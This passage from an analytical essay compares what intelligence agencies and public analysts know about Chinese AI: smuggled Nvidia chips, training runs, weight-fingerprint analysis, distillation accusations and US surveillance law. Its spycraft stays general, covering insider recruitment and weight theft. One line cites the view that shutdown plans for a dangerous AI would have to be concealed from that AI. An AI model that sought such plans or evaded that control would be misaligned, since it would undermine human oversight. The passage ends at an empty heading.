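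Smugglers keep fewer records, so an agency would need intercepted messages between brokers or an informant among the dealers. Either could help measure the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which is the largest unknown in Epoch AI's estimate. If intercepts revealed 20 schemes, and journalists or prosecutors had already exposed five of them, the detection rate would be about 25%, the figure Epoch AI assumed. If they had exposed ten, the rate would be 50%, and Epoch AI's estimate of 530,000 H100e from the export side would fall by roughly half. Because everyone finds large and careless schemes more easily, the overlap would be too high and the estimate of total smuggling too low.

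**Who uses a site.** People who work in a data center often know whose computers they look after. Epoch AI could only call ByteDance a possible user of the Ulanqab campus, but a technician there, or an intercepted message between the operator and its tenant, might confirm or rule this out. The same source might reveal how many racks are in use, which Epoch AI had to infer for Huawei's Horinger campus from a figure for the wider area. To learn whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, an agency would probably need access to the software that assigns work to them.

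**Undisclosed training runs.** An agency could estimate the size of a run from a single message saying that a developer is using 20,000 H100s for 60 days. At 30 to 50% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, the run would use between 3 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's "speculative" label, by comparison, allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction. An agency with training logs could also learn of failed and abandoned runs, which the public seldom hears about.

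Logs wouldn't necessarily show how a developer got more out of each operation. Fist and colleagues note that OpenAI published GPT-3's design, training method and data in 2020, and Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how ability depends on computation and data. Frontier companies now publish much less of this, so an agency would need internal papers or a researcher willing to explain the methods.

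A recruited employee could pass on test scores for unreleased models. Scores from Chinese companies would be the most useful, because METR doesn't review those companies and they could be hiding a lead of a month or two. Scores can mislead without details of the test. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same puzzles. An agency that copied a model's weights (its trained parameters) could run its own tests and might find abilities the developer had missed.

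Copying the weights would be much harder. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says the best state services have more than 1,000 staff and run operations that last for years. They can recruit agents at every level of a company, tamper with hardware before delivery, and study a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions for clues to a model's design. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting weights, told AI Frontiers that most work in an AI company doesn't require direct access to the weights. Far more employees probably know roughly how well the latest model did on its tests, so an agency can track a rival's progress without being able to steal its technology.

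A satellite can photograph new missile silos but can't show what China's leaders mean to do with them, as Zegart points out. She sees no open-source substitute for a spy in a leader's inner circle or for access to an adversary's communications. Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, gives his own views in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal. He thinks only people can supply data stored on computers with no outside connection, or information about how a country would switch off a dangerous AI system, which officials would have to conceal from the AI itself.

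### What no source knows yet

Developers often train small models to predict how a larger one will turn out. Until the larger model's training run ends, an agency could steal only the prediction. If the engineers give a run a 70% chance of beating the previous model, even the best-placed spy can report only that estimate. The estimate is still useful, because the engineers have seen experiments that outsiders haven't. But engineers can be wrong, as OpenAI's apparent disappointment with GPT-4.5's coding suggests.

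Perhaps nobody knows the total number of smuggled chips, but many people each know a part, so an agency could piece it together. But collection can't reveal a decision that nobody has made. An intercept might show that Chinese officials had agreed to fund a national AI project, but not whether they would keep funding it after a disappointing year. CSIS expects governments to ask intelligence agencies more and more questions about technology and society that are "less secrets to steal than mysteries to unravel".

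### A recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television about two days earlier. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations or trying to. They say he was not authorized to attend meetings in the room.

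Investigators wrote in the complaint that meetings in the OpenAI conference room often covered unpublished research, product plans, technical progress, the company's capabilities and its dealings with governments. A working microphone might therefore have revealed how good the unreleased models are and what the company will do next, both of which are hard for public trackers to determine. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026).

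The complaint doesn't accuse him of spying for a government. In a later filing, prosecutors left open whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. They also said a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. In October, a judge ordered him held. By 3 December he was apparently free on a $1 million bond that prosecutors wanted revoked, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), a local news report. His lawyer said he had complied with the conditions of his release.

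If the allegations are true, they show what one insider thought was worth recording. They are a poor guide to how a professional service would work, because the public learns only about people who get caught. In an older case involving documents, US prosecutors in March 2024 accused a former Google engineer of taking more than 500 files on the company's AI infrastructure over a year, according to Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets*. He allegedly pasted the contents into a notes program and converted them to PDFs to avoid Google's security checks. Files like these would help a rival build its own systems, but recorded meetings would be more useful for predicting what a company will do.

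### What US law allows

US rules largely prevent American intelligence agencies from spying on OpenAI, while a foreign service has to worry mainly about getting caught. The rules protect "United States persons." Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that governs US intelligence work, defines these to include citizens, known permanent residents and any company incorporated in the United States that a foreign government does not direct and control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all qualify. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) uses a similar definition.

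| Legal text | Main limits | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| FISA, ordinary court orders | To wiretap a US person inside the country for foreign intelligence, the government must show a special court probable cause that the person is knowingly acting for a foreign power, for example as a spy | In an emergency the Attorney General can approve a wiretap first and apply to the court within seven days |
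| FISA, Section 702 | Agencies can't target US persons or anyone inside the United States, or target a foreigner abroad as a way of reaching a particular person in the country | They need no individual court order to target foreigners abroad, and can keep some messages between those targets and Americans under privacy rules |
| Executive Order 12333 | Agencies can't collect foreign intelligence inside the country in order to learn about US persons' domestic activities, and can't normally join an American organization secretly | They can use public information and anything a company agrees to share; the Attorney General's procedures allow secret participation when it is essential to a lawful purpose |
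| Executive Order 14086 (2022) | Agencies can't collect foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage | They can collect them to protect the security of the United States or its allies |

These rules leave Chinese developers largely open to US collection. Under Section 702, the NSA could target a DeepSeek researcher in Hangzhou without an individual warrant, and an American e-mail or cloud company would have to help. In 2024 Congress extended this duty to many other companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, probably including some data-center operators. Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, so its terms can change.

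If the DeepSeek researcher wrote to a friend at Anthropic, the NSA could collect that message too. The agency would normally have to leave the friend's name out of its reports unless readers needed the name to understand the intelligence. Under the 2022 order, agencies could collect a DeepSeek training method to judge China's progress, but not to help OpenAI compete.

An American company that merely builds a powerful model doesn't meet the test for a FISA wiretap, however dangerous the model might be. The FBI can investigate a suspected crime with an ordinary warrant, and Congress can require companies to report to the government. Agencies can also buy data. An advisory group to the Director of National Intelligence, cited by CSIS, found that commercial data now covers nearly everyone in detail that once required targeted collection. Purchased location records might show which engineers visit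 a new data center, but they wouldn't contain a model's test scores.

For American companies, Fist and colleagues therefore recommend disclosure and cooperation instead of spying. They suggest that CAISI place staff inside frontier companies so that the government would know about major research projects and models in internal use. Companies might hesitate to share much because the information would go to the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. He also chairs the White House task force that is using existing law to get AI companies to behave responsibly, according to Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*. Companies may find it hard to separate what they tell him as an intelligence official from what they tell him as a regulator.

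The rules that limit US spying on American companies matter more for AI than for most technologies because the most advanced models are American. US agencies can spy most freely on foreign companies, which are several months behind, while a Chinese or Saudi service faces no such rules at home when it targets the American leaders. The US government could therefore know less about a model in San Francisco than a foreign service does, unless the company volunteers the information.

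### Understanding what the agencies collect

Case officers, who recruit and manage human sources, rarely have training in AI. Mulligan worries that one could hear talk of recurrent neural networks or extreme ultraviolet lithography (a method of printing advanced chips) without realizing it was worth reporting. Headquarters can send officers a list of questions, but an officer who doesn't know the subject will miss anything not on it. Mulligan recommends basic AI training for all case officers, with specialists at headquarters to handle the technical details. Basic training might not be enough to recognize some of the most useful facts. For example, a remark that a company now spends as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pre-training would sound like jargon to most people, though it implies a large change in how the company builds models.

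Hiring specialists is slow because security clearances take months or years, while METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months. CSIS thinks employing full-time experts on every new technology would be wasteful and prefers outside consultants for narrow questions. Fist and colleagues also recommend contracts with private AI specialists. Outside experts would help, but the people who know most about frontier models usually work for the companies that make them and might have an interest in how the government judges a rival.

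Agencies also have more material than they can read. Zegart describes a soldier in the Middle East who received 10,000 classified e-mails in 120 days. Agencies may also dismiss the right report after reading it. Israel obtained Hamas's attack plan at least a year before October 2023, and an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise matched it. CSIS concludes that fixed assumptions kept officials from acting. An agency convinced that China is eight months behind could likewise dismiss a good source who reported otherwise.

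Sources and targets can also mislead. Mulligan warns that a paid source who has lost access can now use a language model to invent plausible reports and documents. An officer with little knowledge of AI would have trouble spotting a made-up training run. Fist and colleagues recommend that US agencies help American companies mislead industrial spies, and China could do the same. A Chinese developer might let an intruder find records of a failed run when the real one had succeeded.

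In Mulligan's example, a country uses AI to make ten fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value. If 100 real calls and 1,000 fakes reach an analyst who can't tell them apart, only 9% of what the analyst reads is real. A human source could help by saying which calls took place. If the source is right 90% of the time about both real and fake calls, the analyst keeps 90 real calls and 100 fakes. Human sources and intercepts are therefore more useful together, but with one good source, only 47% of the remaining calls would be real.

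Agencies are slow to publish what they find because publication can expose the source. If six people attended a meeting at a Chinese AI company and Washington announced what they had discussed, the company would suspect those six people. CSIS thinks agencies could publish more than they used to, since public evidence often exists for the same facts. For example, if an agency learned from an intercept which company was using a data center, it might be able to release satellite images and lease documents that pointed to the same company.

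When an agency does publish a conclusion, outsiders usually can't check how the agency reached it. Readers can redo Epoch AI's calculations with different assumptions, but a reader of an intelligence assessment may get only a statement of confidence. Congressional committees can see the classified evidence on the public's behalf, but few of their members are AI specialists. CSIS says that agencies struggle to rebut false claims about surveillance without revealing secrets. Secrecy also hides real mistakes. In 2023, officials released a court opinion that described large numbers of improper FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data.

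### Should agencies collect more?

Fist and colleagues make the most detailed case for more collection. They want the NSA, CIA and FBI to set up a joint unit on Chinese technology, with shared leadership and computer systems. Its targets would include regulators, laboratory executives, research leaders and semiconductor companies. Analysts across the agencies would get access to the raw intercepts and reports from human sources, so they could warn leaders when Chinese AI development posed an imminent danger or someone was evading export controls.

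The argument for wider access has a strong precedent. Zegart recounts that 50 to 60 CIA officials had access to information about two of the September 11 hijackers, yet for about a year and a half nobody put the men on a watchlist or told the FBI. But wider access makes leaks easier. Edward Snowden took an estimated one million pages from the NSA in 2013. Evidence about a Chinese AI company might come from a single employee, and every additional reader increases the risk to that person. A small group of cleared analysts who know AI well might get most of the benefit with less risk of leaks.

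More collection on China would also miss much of what Fist and colleagues worry about. They fear sudden progress from automated research, which is more likely to happen first at an American company. Their disclosure proposals may therefore give the government more warning than the proposed intelligence unit would.

Zegart argues that open-source intelligence will remain "a second-class citizen" as long as it belongs to agencies that prize secrets, and she proposes a separate agency for it. That agency could open offices in technology hubs and hire engineers without waiting for clearances. This would address the shortage of AI expertise more directly than training case officers.

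One objection to an open-source agency is that AI companies are publishing less, so it might have less to work with each year. Public investigators also make mistakes that officials then have to correct, as when Reddit users accused two innocent people after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Zegart acknowledges these errors and the limits of public evidence. She wants open-source work to free spies for the questions only they can answer, so her proposal is compatible with a joint unit on China.

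Mulligan argues that human sources will become more important as AI improves, because AI will make technical collection cheap. Many countries will then have good satellite imagery and data analysis, so the advantage will go to whoever has something extra. He compares this to horse-race betting, where statistical models once made a few people rich but now give little advantage because every serious bettor has one. He also thinks that AI company staff may be open to unusual approaches. Some are conflicted about their work and fear what AI could do to humanity, so an intelligence officer might persuade them to help by arguing that only the United States will develop AI carefully.

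That argument is hard to reconcile with the race among American companies and their 2026 security incidents, which a well-informed researcher would know about. Recruitment is also becoming more dangerous. CSIS says widespread surveillance is making traditional methods "dangerously obsolete" and cites reports that China's security ministry has built an AI system to track American spies. Mulligan agrees that surveillance will make case officers' work harder. He argues only that each additional human report will be worth more, which could be true even if agencies obtain far fewer of them. Each report would also be more expensive and riskier to obtain, so his argument doesn't settle how much agencies should spend on human sources.

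Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues that deterrence between AI powers fails if neither can observe the other. Some strategists hope that a government won't rush to build an overwhelmingly powerful AI if it expects rivals to sabotage the project. The threat works only if rivals can tell that the project exists and how far along it is. They can see a data center but might not see a better training method. Faster progress makes the problem worse, because a report that takes three months to reach a president is more out of date when it arrives.

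Imperfect observation might still deter secret projects. In the earlier example, a project that takes 25 months and runs a 5% risk of discovery each month has a 72% chance of being discovered. A government that expected retaliation might not accept that risk. But a rival would also have to work out what it had discovered, and a mistake could lead it to sabotage an ordinary data center.

Better spying would ease that problem, but it could also be mistaken for an attack. An intruder who can read a training run's logs may also be able to corrupt the run, so a government that finds the intrusion can't be sure of its purpose. Agreed inspections would avoid some of this danger. Fist and colleagues want the United States to develop ways to check how data centers use their chips without exposing sensitive information, but they consider the technology immature. They expect that intelligence agencies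 would have to do much of the checking if governments made a deal before the technology was ready.

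## Cases where public and official knowledge can be compared

Outsiders can rarely tell how well classified collection fills gaps in the public record, because agencies keep most of the results secret. Since January 2025, however, American officials have made several public claims about Chinese AI developers while journalists, companies and independent researchers were investigating the same questions. In these cases, outsiders can compare what the officials added with what was already known outside government, and see how much of the added information others could check.

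### The chips behind DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. According to CNews' *Невзирая на санкции и запреты* (2026), the company said in September 2025 that it had also trained R1, the reasoning model it released that January, mainly on H800s, at a cost of $294,000. Neither statement established which other chips DeepSeek owned.

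In December 2025, journalists reported that DeepSeek was probably using Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China, and that smugglers had taken the servers apart before delivery, according to The Insider's summary, *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель*. On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells. The official thought the chips were probably in the company's data center in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of their use, according to The Straits Times' *China’s DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances, according to Telegraph India's *China's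 DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

The official added a likely region and a link to a particular model, but gave no chip count, document or address. An address would have let analysts study the site in satellite images, as Epoch AI does with two other campuses in Inner Mongolia.

DeepSeek released a preview of the model, V4, on 24 April and said it had optimized V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters reported that Ascends had done some of the training. In July, a transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors leaked. Liang reportedly said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that this many chips could serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of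 its post-training, but finds that the evidence does not establish that Huawei chips did the pre-training.

That transcript would have been valuable to an intelligence service, and it was public. But Liang was seeking money from the people he was speaking to, so he had a reason to make his chip supply sound good.

The best evidence came from model parameters that Chinese developers had released. Will DePue published an analysis of them on 12 November in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers that depend on a starting value, called a seed, and on the hardware layout, including how many processor cores each chip has. Training changes these numbers but leaves traces of the originals. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for one that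 reproduced the traces.

The smaller version of V4 matched a Blackwell chip with 148 cores, and the larger version matched one with 152. Because the method tested many combinations, some would match by accident, but DePue expected the best accidental match to be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. For each of the six models he linked to Blackwells, the strongest match was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

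Nearly nine months after the official spoke, outsiders could confirm the type of chip. The official had expected DeepSeek to remove the signs of it, but one remained in the published parameters. The analysis doesn't show whether the chips were in Inner Mongolia or whether smugglers supplied them. It also shows only which chips generated the model's initial parameters. DePue infers that the same chips trained the model, which is likely, since a developer would have little reason to start a model on one kind of chip and then move it to another.

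The method can't settle the older dispute over which chips DeepSeek used to train V3. V3 matches Nvidia's Hopper generation, but the H800, which DeepSeek reported using, has the same fingerprint as the H100 and H200, which Nvidia could not sell in China when DeepSeek trained V3.

Public analysis can help assess claims about domestic chips. The Chinese company Meituan said it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham found the claim technically feasible but could not verify it independently. DePue later found no Nvidia fingerprint in the model, which makes Meituan's account more credible.

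### Where Moonshot's chips were

In July 2026, the month Moonshot released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company on X of acquiring servers with GB300 chips, a version of Blackwell. He said Moonshot was using them in Thailand, probably to train its models, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026).

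A week later The Information, a technology news site, reported that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Its sources said Moonshot had combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud companies because neither had enough, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. The two accounts agree about the chips but describe the arrangement differently. Both could be true if the Chinese cloud companies had put some of their chips in Thailand.

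DePue's analysis fits Kratsios's claim about the chips, since K3's fingerprint matches the GB200 or GB300. It does not show whether the chips were in Thailand, and the location matters most for deciding whether anyone broke the law. Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally at the time. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the Commerce Department did not announce a rule to restrict such remote access until November. The fingerprint could therefore come from legally rented chips or from smuggled servers.

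Satellite images probably wouldn't have resolved the question either. DePue estimates that training K3 took 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months, with a wider range of 1,000 to 8,000 chips. If each chip and its share of the other equipment draw about 2 kW, 2,000 to 3,000 chips would need 4 to 6 MW. That is below the 10 MW or so at which analysts can reliably recognize a data center from space, though the chips may have been in a larger building shared with other customers.

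Journalists did find documents on a later deal. Bloomberg reported in November, citing filings with Beijing regulators, that Moonshot had signed contracts in August to rent 32 servers with B300s, another Blackwell chip, for 432 million yuan, according to The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts*. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, which would make 256 chips, about a tenth of what K3's training needed. Moonshot signed the contracts after releasing K3, so they show that it could get Blackwells but not how it trained that model.

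The White House's accusation doesn't seem to have ended Moonshot's search for chips. Four people told CNBC that the company had tried to rent Blackwells in Europe this year, and one of them said the talks continued after Kratsios's post. None of them knew of a completed deal.

American officials and journalists had alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot used Blackwells. DePue also found the same traces in recent models from MiniMax and Ant Group, which officials had not publicly accused, though intelligence agencies may have known about them already. The newest models he could read from Alibaba, Z.ai and Tencent matched the older Hopper chips.

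### Copying through a model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often use it legitimately, for example to make a small, cheap version of their own large model. American companies object when rivals distill their models without permission.

In the DeepSeek case, the companies had the evidence before the government said anything. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service, according to Just Security. In January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details.

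More detailed accusations followed in February 2026, when Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. OpenAI made similar accusations. In April Kratsios described "industrial-scale" campaigns in a memo, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

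In September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published their own account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three that Anthropic had named. They listed the American models that several of the companies had copied from and described the methods, such as resellers called "transfer stations" that hide where a request comes from, and pools of premium accounts shared among developers.

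The agencies also judged that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". Of their judgements, this is the most likely to draw on secret sources, because an American company's logs can show suspicious accounts but not what officials in Beijing know. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the agencies did not explain how they reached it.

Some of the details look careless. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5's release would still fall outside the period they give. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. These slips suggest treating the lists as rough, but they don't refute the main accusation, which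 several American companies made separately.

The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. The amounts they give don't establish that. They write that the six companies extracted billions of tokens. If one company had taken 10 billion, that would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. The copying may still have been very valuable, because a small amount of good data can matter a great deal in post-training. Measuring its value would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the Chinese companies could do that.

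The agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's published cost of $5.6 million for V3 has the same problem. They call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the copied data. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $150,000, about 3% of the published figure. The larger cost that DeepSeek avoided would be the research behind the answers, which American companies had paid for, and there is no good way to price DeepSeek's share of it.

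The agencies write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, repeating a claim Kratsios made in July. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Anthropic soon shut off access for everyone because the Commerce Department had put the model under export controls. Moonshot released K3 in July. If K3's main training run took two to three months, as DePue estimates, the Fable 5 data could have shaped only the last stages of training.

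OpenAI and Anthropic could check the accusations against their own records, though they compete with the companies they accuse and gain from restrictions on them. The government may have relied partly on those records. If so, the company statements and the official notice rest partly on the same evidence and are not fully independent confirmations.

The agencies' advice could also make public tracking harder. They tell American companies to look for accounts that run around the clock or hit their usage limit immediately. Companies can then switch suspicious accounts to a weaker model without telling the users, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A researcher who runs thousands of benchmark questions through a new account would look much the same, and could publish the weaker model's score by mistake.

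### Did GLM-5.2 surprise the agencies?

In late June 2026, shortly after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* that China and Japan had come closer to the best American models "faster than intelligence agencies anticipated". If the report is true, it would be the most direct evidence available on whether secret collection works better than public tracking.

The claim is thinly sourced. Axios named no agency, official or document for it, and did not report what the agencies had expected. According to unnamed officials cited elsewhere in the article, the rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain a warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The article's Japanese example, Sakana AI's Fugu Ultra, switches between other companies' models, so it is poor evidence that Japan can train a frontier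 model of its own. The article also came out before Kimi K3, so it can't show that K3 surprised anyone.

An analyst who had extended the public trend would not have been surprised by GLM-5.2's overall ability. Epoch AI had measured an average gap of seven months between Chinese and American models since 2023, and CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind. The agencies may have been surprised by its hacking skills, where CAISI measured a gap of about four months, or they may have assumed that export controls would slow China more than they did.

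The Five Eyes warning was an official statement with named authors, but it was general. The agencies warned that AI would seriously increase cyber threats and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months." CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had already been publishing scores on simulated attacks that pointed the same way. The alliance added authority, which may matter more than new facts when the aim is to get company boards to act.

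Outsiders find it hardest to learn what Chinese companies have not released, and neither the article nor the warning helps with this. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible" that these companies had very good private models, but he gave no evidence. If the agencies have a secret source on the question, neither the officials Axios cited nor the Five Eyes mentioned any findings from it.

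### A report with a classified annex

On 20 November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It has a classified annex, and its public part draws on different kinds of evidence. According to the Homeland Security Committee, investigators spent seven months gathering documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings, held closed meetings with agencies and researchers, and used published research. The Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) adds that the inquiry covered where the models came from and whether their developers had used unauthorized distillation.

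The finding that Chinese models are in wide use rests largely on commercial data. OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to many models, reported that in August 60% of American token requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren 2026) reports the committees' warning that such data could greatly understate actual use, because companies that run a model on their own computers leave no billing record. Spying on China wouldn't reveal this use either, because the developer doesn't know who is running its model.

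The evidence on why American firms choose these models came from the three companies, which cited price, speed, performance and the freedom to adapt the models to their own data. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. This information was neither public nor classified. The committees got it by asking companies that had reason to cooperate with Congress, which neither Epoch AI nor the CIA could do.

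The committees cite the agencies' September notice among their sources on distillation. To the extent that they relied on it, their conclusion doesn't independently confirm it. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also lists hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories as the basis of the findings. The classified briefings may have included better evidence, but a reader of the public part can't tell.

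The committees' evidence on security is weaker still. They warn that Chinese models may carry risks that ordinary tests don't detect. Uren calls this part "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system could have hard-to-detect flaws. The claim is also difficult to disprove, because the committees would expect clean test results whether or not the models had hidden flaws. A documented case of such a flaw would settle the question, and the classified annex might describe one. DoorDash told investigators that it already treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, which is a sensible precaution whichever country the model comes from.

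The committees' chairmen were also repeating what public tests had shown when they wrote that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity. They relied on a September report by an American developer, which found that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, then five months old. In June, CAISI had already publicly estimated the gap at about four months.

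### The cases in one table

| Case | First public sign | First official statement | What officials added | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's Blackwells | Press reports, December 2025 | Unnamed official, 23 February 2026 | A likely region and a link to the next model | Chip type yes, in November 2026; location and supply route no |
| Kimi K3's Blackwells | The official statement itself; press report a week later | Michael Kratsios, July 2026 | GB300 chips in Thailand | Chip type yes, though not GB300 as opposed to GB200; location no |
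| Distillation | OpenAI's evidence, reported January 2025 | David Sacks, January 2025; agencies' notice, September 2026 | Three more company names, methods, a judgement about Beijing | Only American AI companies, and only for their own services |
| Speed of Chinese progress | GLM-5.2's release, 16 June 2026 | Five Eyes warning and unnamed officials, late June 2026 | A general warning; a claim of surprise | The model's ability yes; the surprise no |
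| Risks of using Chinese models | Usage data and public tests | House report, 20 November 2026 | Evidence from three companies; a classified annex | Usage and test results partly; the annex no |

### Why the record understates the agencies

In the cases in this table, officials knew little that outsiders didn't. But the table can include only cases in which officials chose to speak, and, as Zegart noted, successes often stay secret, so officials may know more than it shows.

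Selective disclosure can make agencies appear to learn of developments first much less often than they do. Suppose that agencies learn of 40 out of 100 important developments first and the public learns of the other 60 first. To protect their sources, officials discuss only 10% of the developments the agencies learned of first, but they comment on half of the others, which are already in the news. The public record would then contain 34 cases, and the agencies would have been first in four of them, or 12%, instead of the true 40%. These percentages are invented, but the public record will understate how often agencies are first whenever officials are less willing to discuss those cases.

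The date of a statement can also mislead, because officials may have known the information before they decided to talk. In the Supermicro case, the government acted long before it said anything in public. The official who spoke about DeepSeek in February 2026 might have known about the Blackwells before the press did in December. That official was right about the chips two months before DeepSeek published the parameters that let DePue test the claim. This suggests the government had a real source, but it could have been relying on the same informants as the journalists.

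Other distortions make officials look better than they are. They can choose claims that help a policy. The statement about DeepSeek came while Washington was debating whether to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, and people on both sides of the debate used it. An unnamed official who is wrong also faces few consequences, and nobody may ever find out. DePue could test the claim about V4 only because DeepSeek had published the model's parameters.

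## Using public estimates to decide what to collect in secret

No agency can investigate every gap in the public record. Published estimates can help an agency choose, because they come with intervals, and a wide interval marks something outsiders know little about, though officials may know more than they say. *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition*, from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, argues more generally that open data could focus secret collection on the most important targets.

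### The largest unknowns in China's compute

Zakaria's count of China's compute gives a 90% interval for each of four sources of chips. An agency can use these to work out which source adds most to the uncertainty of the total. The usual measure is variance, which grows with the square of the spread. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the total. Using the width of each interval as its spread gives:

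share of variance = width² ÷ sum of the four squared widths

| Source | Width of interval (million H100e) | Width squared | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1.20 | 1.44 | 47% |
| Smuggled chips | 1.15 | 1.33 | 43% |
| Chips made in China | 0.54 | 0.29 | 9% |
| Legal purchases | 0.175 | 0.03 | 1% |

An agent who discovered the exact number of legally purchased chips would narrow the interval for the total by less than 1%. Halving the interval for rented chips would narrow the total's interval by 19%, and halving the intervals for both rented and smuggled chips would narrow it by 43%.

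The estimate for rented chips also suggests where to start collecting. In ChinaTalk, Zakaria calls it the "mother of all uncertainties" and says its biggest variable is a single ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. One well-placed source there could improve the figure for all of China. He knows least about the smaller cloud companies, some of which have told him about persistent requests from Chinese customers.

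The order of the top two sources is uncertain. With Epoch AI's interval for smuggling instead of Zakaria's, smuggled chips account for 49% of the variance and rented chips for 41%. The errors in the two estimates are probably linked. Still, the calculation shows that both sources deserve far more attention than legal purchases.

### When a wide interval doesn't matter

Suppose officials would require cloud companies to check their customers if Chinese firms rented more than 500,000 H100e abroad. Zakaria's interval starts at 600,000, which leaves less than a 5% chance that the true number is below 500,000. Learning the exact number would almost never change the decision, even though this estimate is the most uncertain of the four. If the threshold were a million, close to his central estimate, learning the exact number would reverse the decision almost half the time.

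The best target also depends on the question. A government that wants to know how much compute China would have left if foreign cloud companies cut it off can ignore rented chips. Smuggled chips then account for 80% of the remaining variance and Chinese-made chips for 18%.

Some important unknowns also fall outside the published intervals. Zakaria's interval for Chinese-made chips covers their number and rated speed, but he leaves open whether they perform as their makers claim. At half their rated speed, they would amount to 452,000 H100e, well below the low end of his interval. Finding out may not require secret collection. Zakaria is waiting for Huawei hardware to appear in ClusterMAX, a public rating of AI cloud services.

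An agency would therefore need to keep some of its effort for questions nobody has estimated.

### Requiring disclosure instead

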